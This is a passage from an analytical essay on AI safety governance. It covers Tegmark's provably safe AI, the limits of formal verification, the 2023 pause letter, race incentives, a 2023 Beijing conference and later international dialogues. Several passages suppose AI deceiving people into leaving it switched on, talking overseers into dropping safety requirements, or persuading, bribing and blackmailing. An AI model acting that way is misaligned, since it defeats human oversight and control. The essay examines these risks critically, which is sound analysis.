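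*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review that Tegmark co-wrote, found that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" before it achieved most of its goals. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a network doesn't divide neatly into parts that each do one job. Other methods of dividing it lack solid theoretical foundations. After finding the parts, researchers have to describe what each one does and test whether the description is right. *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* (Robinson, 2026) called people's understanding of how AI reasons "startlingly limited".

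One line of research uses interpretability to help prove how well networks perform. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but researchers who understand how the network works should be able to find a shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on one-layer networks that pick the largest number in a list, and better understanding led to shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a faithful explanation allows a stronger guarantee.

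The obstacle was small errors with no pattern. An explanation never matches a network exactly, and a worst-case proof has to assume that all the mismatches add up in the most harmful way. *Compact Proofs* suggests that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases. Those would be useful in ordinary engineering, but Tegmark wants protection from a superintelligent adversary, which would look for cases the guarantees don't cover.

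Tegmark has two reasons for optimism. In the December 2023 talk he predicted that most of a large model's parameters would turn out to store facts, so researchers would need to prove things only about the small part that contains its algorithms. In a later talk with the same title, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) also conjectures that a more intelligent network can put more of its knowledge into code. He gives the example that people can write down some of what they know, while cats can't code.

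Having a network write down its own knowledge may be easier than having researchers take it apart, but Tegmark and Omohundro had already warned in 2023 that a system might need to be at least as capable as AGI to explain itself this well, and by then it might be too late. In that case, developers would have to train the dangerous system first and control it while it wrote its safer replacement.

The replacement must also perform well enough that people will use it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because neural networks succeed by learning well, and ordinary software can be just as efficient once the learning is done. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. The binary adder supports Tegmark's view, but short programs for addition were already known. Nobody has extracted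 a readable program that translates or converses as well as a language model.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a more abstract limit in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. Under their strict definitions, a system can't have all three of these properties: it never makes a false claim, it is trusted never to make one, and it always matches or exceeds human ability. The result has limited bearing on Tegmark's plan, because a system lacks the third property if people do even one task better. A verified program for flying a rocket, one of Tegmark's examples, doesn't have to match people at every task.

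### Specifying harm in the physical world

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro put off requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with easier ones, for instance that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A system could meet that requirement and still let in someone who talked an employee into giving away a password. They warn in the paper that AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so they want hardware to enforce the rules for the most dangerous actions.

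Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. The Hypothesis maintainer says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while predicting a new virus's effects would require modelling a human body for years. One reader replied that a machine could instead carry a proof that it cannot make certain known pathogens. This is much more realistic, but it would not protect against a pathogen that isn't on the list, which a capable AI might design.

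Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers who formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 proved that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. A buyer also can't easily tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't see which system is replying.

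Tegmark and Omohundro recognise much of this. Their list of unsolved problems includes detecting every physically possible form of tampering, building provably reliable sensors and limiting the errors in models of physical devices. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), argues that revisions to physics could also undermine a proof. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, apparently Omohundro, accepts most of Dickson's specific points but argues that formal methods are still worth pursuing, because people will soon face much more powerful adversaries and AI will be much better at mathematics.

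Tegmark had already allowed for something weaker than certainty. In December 2023 he proposed making AGI illegal unless it came with provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least", and compared this with the rules for new drugs. Limiting the probability of harm is easier than proving that harm is impossible, but the limit still depends on a model of the world, and nobody can prove that the model includes everything important.

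### Proofs written by AI

Tegmark's prediction that AI would learn to supply the proofs has held up best. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing the code and proving it correct the two really hard steps. By November 2025, Tegmark could report that AI had proved 96% of the programs in a test correct, up from 68% a year earlier. When AI wrote both the code and the proof from a specification supplied by people, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, a language also used for checking mathematics. His team was also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

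These figures are a year old and probably understate what AI can do now. OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 shows that AI can find and formalise proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. The same methods are spreading to software. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* (November 2026) reports that AI and Lean are helping to automate work that once needed specialists. *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (Shafto, Ono and Kominers, 2026) calls for mathematical verification to become a national mission. A shortage of people who can write proofs is no longer a strong objection to Tegmark's plan.

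The Navier–Stokes result also illustrates the remaining objections. Mathematicians had stated the problem exactly before any AI worked on it, but nobody has written a comparable statement of what it means for people to stay in control of AI. The proof also shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, as Live Science reported in September 2026. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so a correct proof about the equations, which only approximate water, can still be wrong about the water itself.

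Better proofs also make the specification more important, since it becomes the main place where a serious mistake can go unnoticed. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of writing it, with AGI helping them make sure nothing is missing. But if an untrustworthy AI advises people to leave out a requirement, the code may satisfy the remaining ones, and the checker will accept the proof.

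## The pause letter, the race and the answers of other speakers

Russell's design and Tegmark's plan both needed years of further research, and in 2023 companies were already racing to build stronger models. The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), was meant to gain time. It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

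During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would check that labs followed them. Any system that met the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and make companies liable for harm. Research on making existing models safer and easier to interpret would continue.

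The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023. The Future of Life Institute counted 31,810 in August 2026, so nearly nine in ten signatories signed in the first six weeks. They included Russell, Tegmark, Bengio, Elon Musk and Omohundro. Sharma (2025) quotes Russell's explanation that governments move slowly and regulation needed a chance to catch up.

The signatories did not say how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. Six months was also a very short time to write protocols that would make such systems safe, since nobody could explain how GPT-4 produced its answers. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed anyway. In an interview with Shen (2023) for a Shanghai newspaper, he said AI companies were all investing in large models, but few explained how they would guard against the risks. He thought a six-month pause was worth trying but not enough.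 Another Chinese signatory, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, hoped for a better way to coordinate big companies' work on language models.

Tegmark discussed the letter on stage in Beijing after the moderator said that a few of its signatories were in the room. According to PingWest's captions, he told the audience to carry on with almost everything they were doing, because the pause would mainly affect "some Western companies right now". He wanted AI to become more like biotechnology, where a company must persuade government experts that a new medicine is safe before selling it. He said that biotechnology was thriving under these rules, while investment in nuclear power had collapsed after the Fukushima accident.

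But a powerful AI system might be dangerous before anyone sells it. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) asked Tegmark whether it would be too late once there was something to test. Tegmark replied that governments also regulate laboratory research on dangerous viruses. When Albergotti pointed out that laboratories can still leak, Tegmark said the rules should be stricter.

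### Why no company stops alone

At the forum on 10 June, Russell said his biggest concern was the seemingly unconstrained competition between technology companies. According to Wallstreetcn, he said the companies had made clear that they would keep developing more powerful systems whatever the risks. A company that stops alone can expect to lose customers, staff and investors to its competitors, who will build the dangerous system anyway.

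Tegmark expected the new alarm about AI to improve relations between China and the West. While people saw AI only as a source of power, he told the conference, everyone wanted to get it first. Once they accepted that it could kill everyone, they would see an arms race as a "suicide race", in which it doesn't matter who wins.

A simple example shows how far this argument goes. Suppose two companies can each race or hold back. If they make the same choice, each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 90 and the other earns 10. Any racing, by one company or both, carries the same risk of losing control of AI, in which case both end up with 0. The average results for one company are:

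| Risk of losing control | Company's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Race | 81 | 45 |
| 10% | Hold back | 50 | 9 |
| 60% | Race | 36 | 20 |
| 60% | Hold back | 50 | 4 |

When the risk is 10%, a company does better by racing whatever the other company does, although both would be better off if they both held back. When the risk is 60%, a company does better by holding back, but only if the other does too. The threshold between these two cases is a risk of about 44%. Assigning extinction a value below 0 lowers that threshold, but a company that expects its competitor to race still does better by racing.

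Tegmark was right that fear can change the incentives, but only if the companies believe the risk is high and can check on each other. The letter addressed the second condition by demanding a verifiable pause, but convincing the companies of the risk was harder. Tegmark told Albergotti that they were driving at full speed towards a cliff in thick fog, with a lot of money just over the edge. Many also believed that whoever got there first would gain enough power to stop the others, which made winning look even more valuable.

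### Tegmark's appeal to China

Tegmark told the conference that China was "uniquely positioned" to help govern AI. The phrase appears in the captions and in the state-run Global Times, which put his remarks under a subheading about China's "unique role". His reasons were that China was a leading scientific power with growing international influence, and that its long history had given it a tradition of thinking far ahead. When Zhang Yaqin asked him to grade AI governance around the world, Tegmark ranked China first, Europe second and the United States third, saying China had done the most to regulate AI. He gave humanity as a whole a low grade.

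Tegmark made much the same case to an American news outlet that September. In Beijing he had reasons to praise his hosts, and a pause that mainly affected Western companies would have done his audience little harm, but he was now speaking to Americans. He said that technology lobbyists exaggerated the problem of competition with China to block regulation, and that the Chinese Communist Party was terrified of a Chinese company building a superintelligence and overthrowing it. He argued that each government should therefore restrain its own companies out of self-interest and then negotiate with the others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

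This argument works best for private companies. A government that runs its own AI project may expect to gain power from winning the race and trust itself to keep control. Global Times also quoted Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who thought geopolitical tensions would make international rules difficult. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022.

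### Russell and Yao

Russell and Yao spoke to each other on stage, but Wallstreetcn reports their views separately, without their replies to each other. Yao said that people need to solve their own problems before they consider how to control AI. He also said that the world had a window, before anyone built AGI or an arms race began, in which to agree on how to govern the technology.

Yao's call for an early agreement suggests that he wanted something like common rules among people who still disagree about a great deal, since people will never settle all their conflicts. Russell thought that companies were already competing without restraint, so Yao was also more hopeful than Russell about the time left, unless he meant only a race between countries.

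Yao then warned against assuming that machines are fair. They may try to change people's behaviour, he said, or "more accurately", their owners may want to change other people's behaviour and hide this behind complex programs. Russell has often made the first point about social media, and blames a badly chosen objective. Yao's correction suggests that the machine may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

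Conflicts between people's preferences are a serious problem for a machine designed to serve "human preferences". Suppose an action is worth +10 to the machine's owner and −30 to a stranger. In an assistance game with the owner alone, the machine proposes the action and the owner allows it, as the theorems predict, and the stranger has no way to switch the machine off. Making the machine less certain about what its owner wants doesn't help, because the owner does want the action.

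In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that machines should take everyone's preferences into account, and he rejects a robot that is loyal to its owner and indifferent to everyone else. But someone has to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and even perfect knowledge of both people's preferences might not settle that. Owners would also have a reason to buy the more loyal machine unless the law prevented it, so Russell's design needs the kind of agreement Yao was asking for. Tegmark's proofs need it too, because he leaves the conduct of owners to policy.

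### LeCun, Altman and Hinton

The other famous guests gave separate speeches, and none debated Russell or Tegmark at the conference. LeCun came closest, because Tegmark spoke after him and replied to some of his points once he had left.

LeCun agreed that people could not control language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. He argued that if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be right about 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. He predicted that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use such models.

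The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Models that check and revise their work can recover, as the agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof must have done many times. The deadline for LeCun's prediction is June 2028, but so far the leading companies have kept building on language models.

LeCun wanted to replace them with systems that plan. Such a system would use a model of the world to predict the results of different actions, score each result by adding up penalties, and choose the actions with the lowest total. Designers would build in some penalties permanently as safety guardrails. He said this would make the systems "subservient to humans and safe".

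Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's chief scientist for machine learning, asked what would happen if the cost module did not work as specified. LeCun replied that designing the costs would take careful engineering but would be "fairly straightforward", and that a single mistake would not let AI escape and take over the world. He compared asking whether superintelligence can be safe to asking an engineer in 1930 about the safety of turbojets, which nobody had yet invented.

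If it is too early to say that superintelligence can't be made safe, it is also too early to be "pretty sure", as LeCun was, that it will be. Engineers made jet engines reliable by studying failures and correcting them, but LeCun's system, with its built-in costs, is close to the fixed-objective design that Russell expects to resist correction. LeCun also said that people should "of course" be scared if superintelligence turned out to be a language model of the current kind, but he didn't think such models could become superintelligent.

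Tegmark challenged LeCun's claim that language models have no knowledge of the reality behind their text. He described a network that researchers had trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Although the lists didn't describe the board, the researchers found a model of the 8 × 8 grid and its pieces inside the network. This is good evidence that a system can learn about a world from symbols alone, but an Othello board is tiny and the moves completely determine what is on it. Tegmark also objected to LeCun calling him a "doomer", and said he was the more optimistic of the two about understanding future AI systems.

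Altman told the AI Safety and Alignment Forum that AI might surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain" within ten years. According to Synced, he proposed that countries agree on international norms and standards through an inclusive process, and that they build trust, through verification, that others are developing powerful systems safely. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and suggested that researchers begin by sharing their work on safety. Synced's text has "API" in several places where he almost certainly said "AGI".

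Companies in a race would need verification to hold back together. But neither Synced nor Global Times reports that Altman offered to slow down OpenAI, whose next models the pause letter would have stopped. The letter's signatories had quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and had replied that this point was "now".

In the closing talk, Hinton said he knew of no case in which less intelligent things controlled much more intelligent ones. He also thought superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he had once expected. He worried most that it would become extremely good at deceiving people and could then get them to do whatever served its goals. Such deception is a problem for Russell's off switch, since a person who relies on the machine for information may be deceived into leaving it on. A machine could not deceive Tegmark's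 proof checker this way, though it might still deceive the people who write the specification.

Hinton mentioned one small advantage, which is that AI systems are built by people and so may lack the aggressive goals that evolution gave to humans and their relatives. His examples of control all come from evolved creatures, so they are an uncertain guide to machines. He offered no solution and hoped that young researchers in the audience would find one.

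### After the conference

No pause took place. On 22 September 2023, six months after the letter's date, Semafor published Albergotti's interview with Tegmark, who said he had never expected an immediate halt. He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he pointed to Senate hearings and opinion polls as signs of success. The letter received enormous attention, but it failed by its own standard because its signatories had asked for more than a discussion.

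The institute later asked for much more. Its Statement on Superintelligence, from autumn 2025, calls for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio were among the early signatories, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. By August 2026, more than 134,000 people had signed.

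Scientists from China and the West also began to meet regularly. In October 2023, Russell, Yao, Bengio and Zhang Yaqin convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, near Oxford. Three of the four had spoken at the BAAI Conference in June, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI's announcement, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), does not say the conference led to the dialogues. Tegmark, Zeng Yi and BAAI chairman Zhang Hongjiang were among the signatories of the meeting's joint statement.

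The signatories wanted governments to require registration of powerful models and to define red lines that would trigger immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. They wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also warned that "even aligned AI systems could destabilize or disempower existing institutions", which is close to Yao's concern about owners.

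BAAI helped host the next dialogue, in Beijing in 2024, where the scientists worked on red lines in more detail. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists Huang Tiejun, who became BAAI's chairman, among the signatories. In Shanghai in July 2025, Yao, Hinton and Russell signed a statement about keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control. The statement cited evidence that existing systems had deceived their developers.

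The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). This time the main subject was what people might do with AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the warning that groups with little technical skill could gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities within a year. The scientists presented this partly as a warning about later dangers, including loss of control.

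In 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for ways to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏* that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the off-switch paper with Russell. The signatories were especially worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control.

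The statement's signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down when necessary. Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not ask anyone to stop at once. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei went further and proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, though he still opposed a general pause. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that Altman had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September.

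Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed in May 2026 to an official dialogue on AI, after a two-year freeze, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A former American diplomat warned in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks had turned into exchanges of grievances or broken down over unrelated issues. In September the two presidents agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

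US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could give each country some of the information it would need about the other for a joint slowdown. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.
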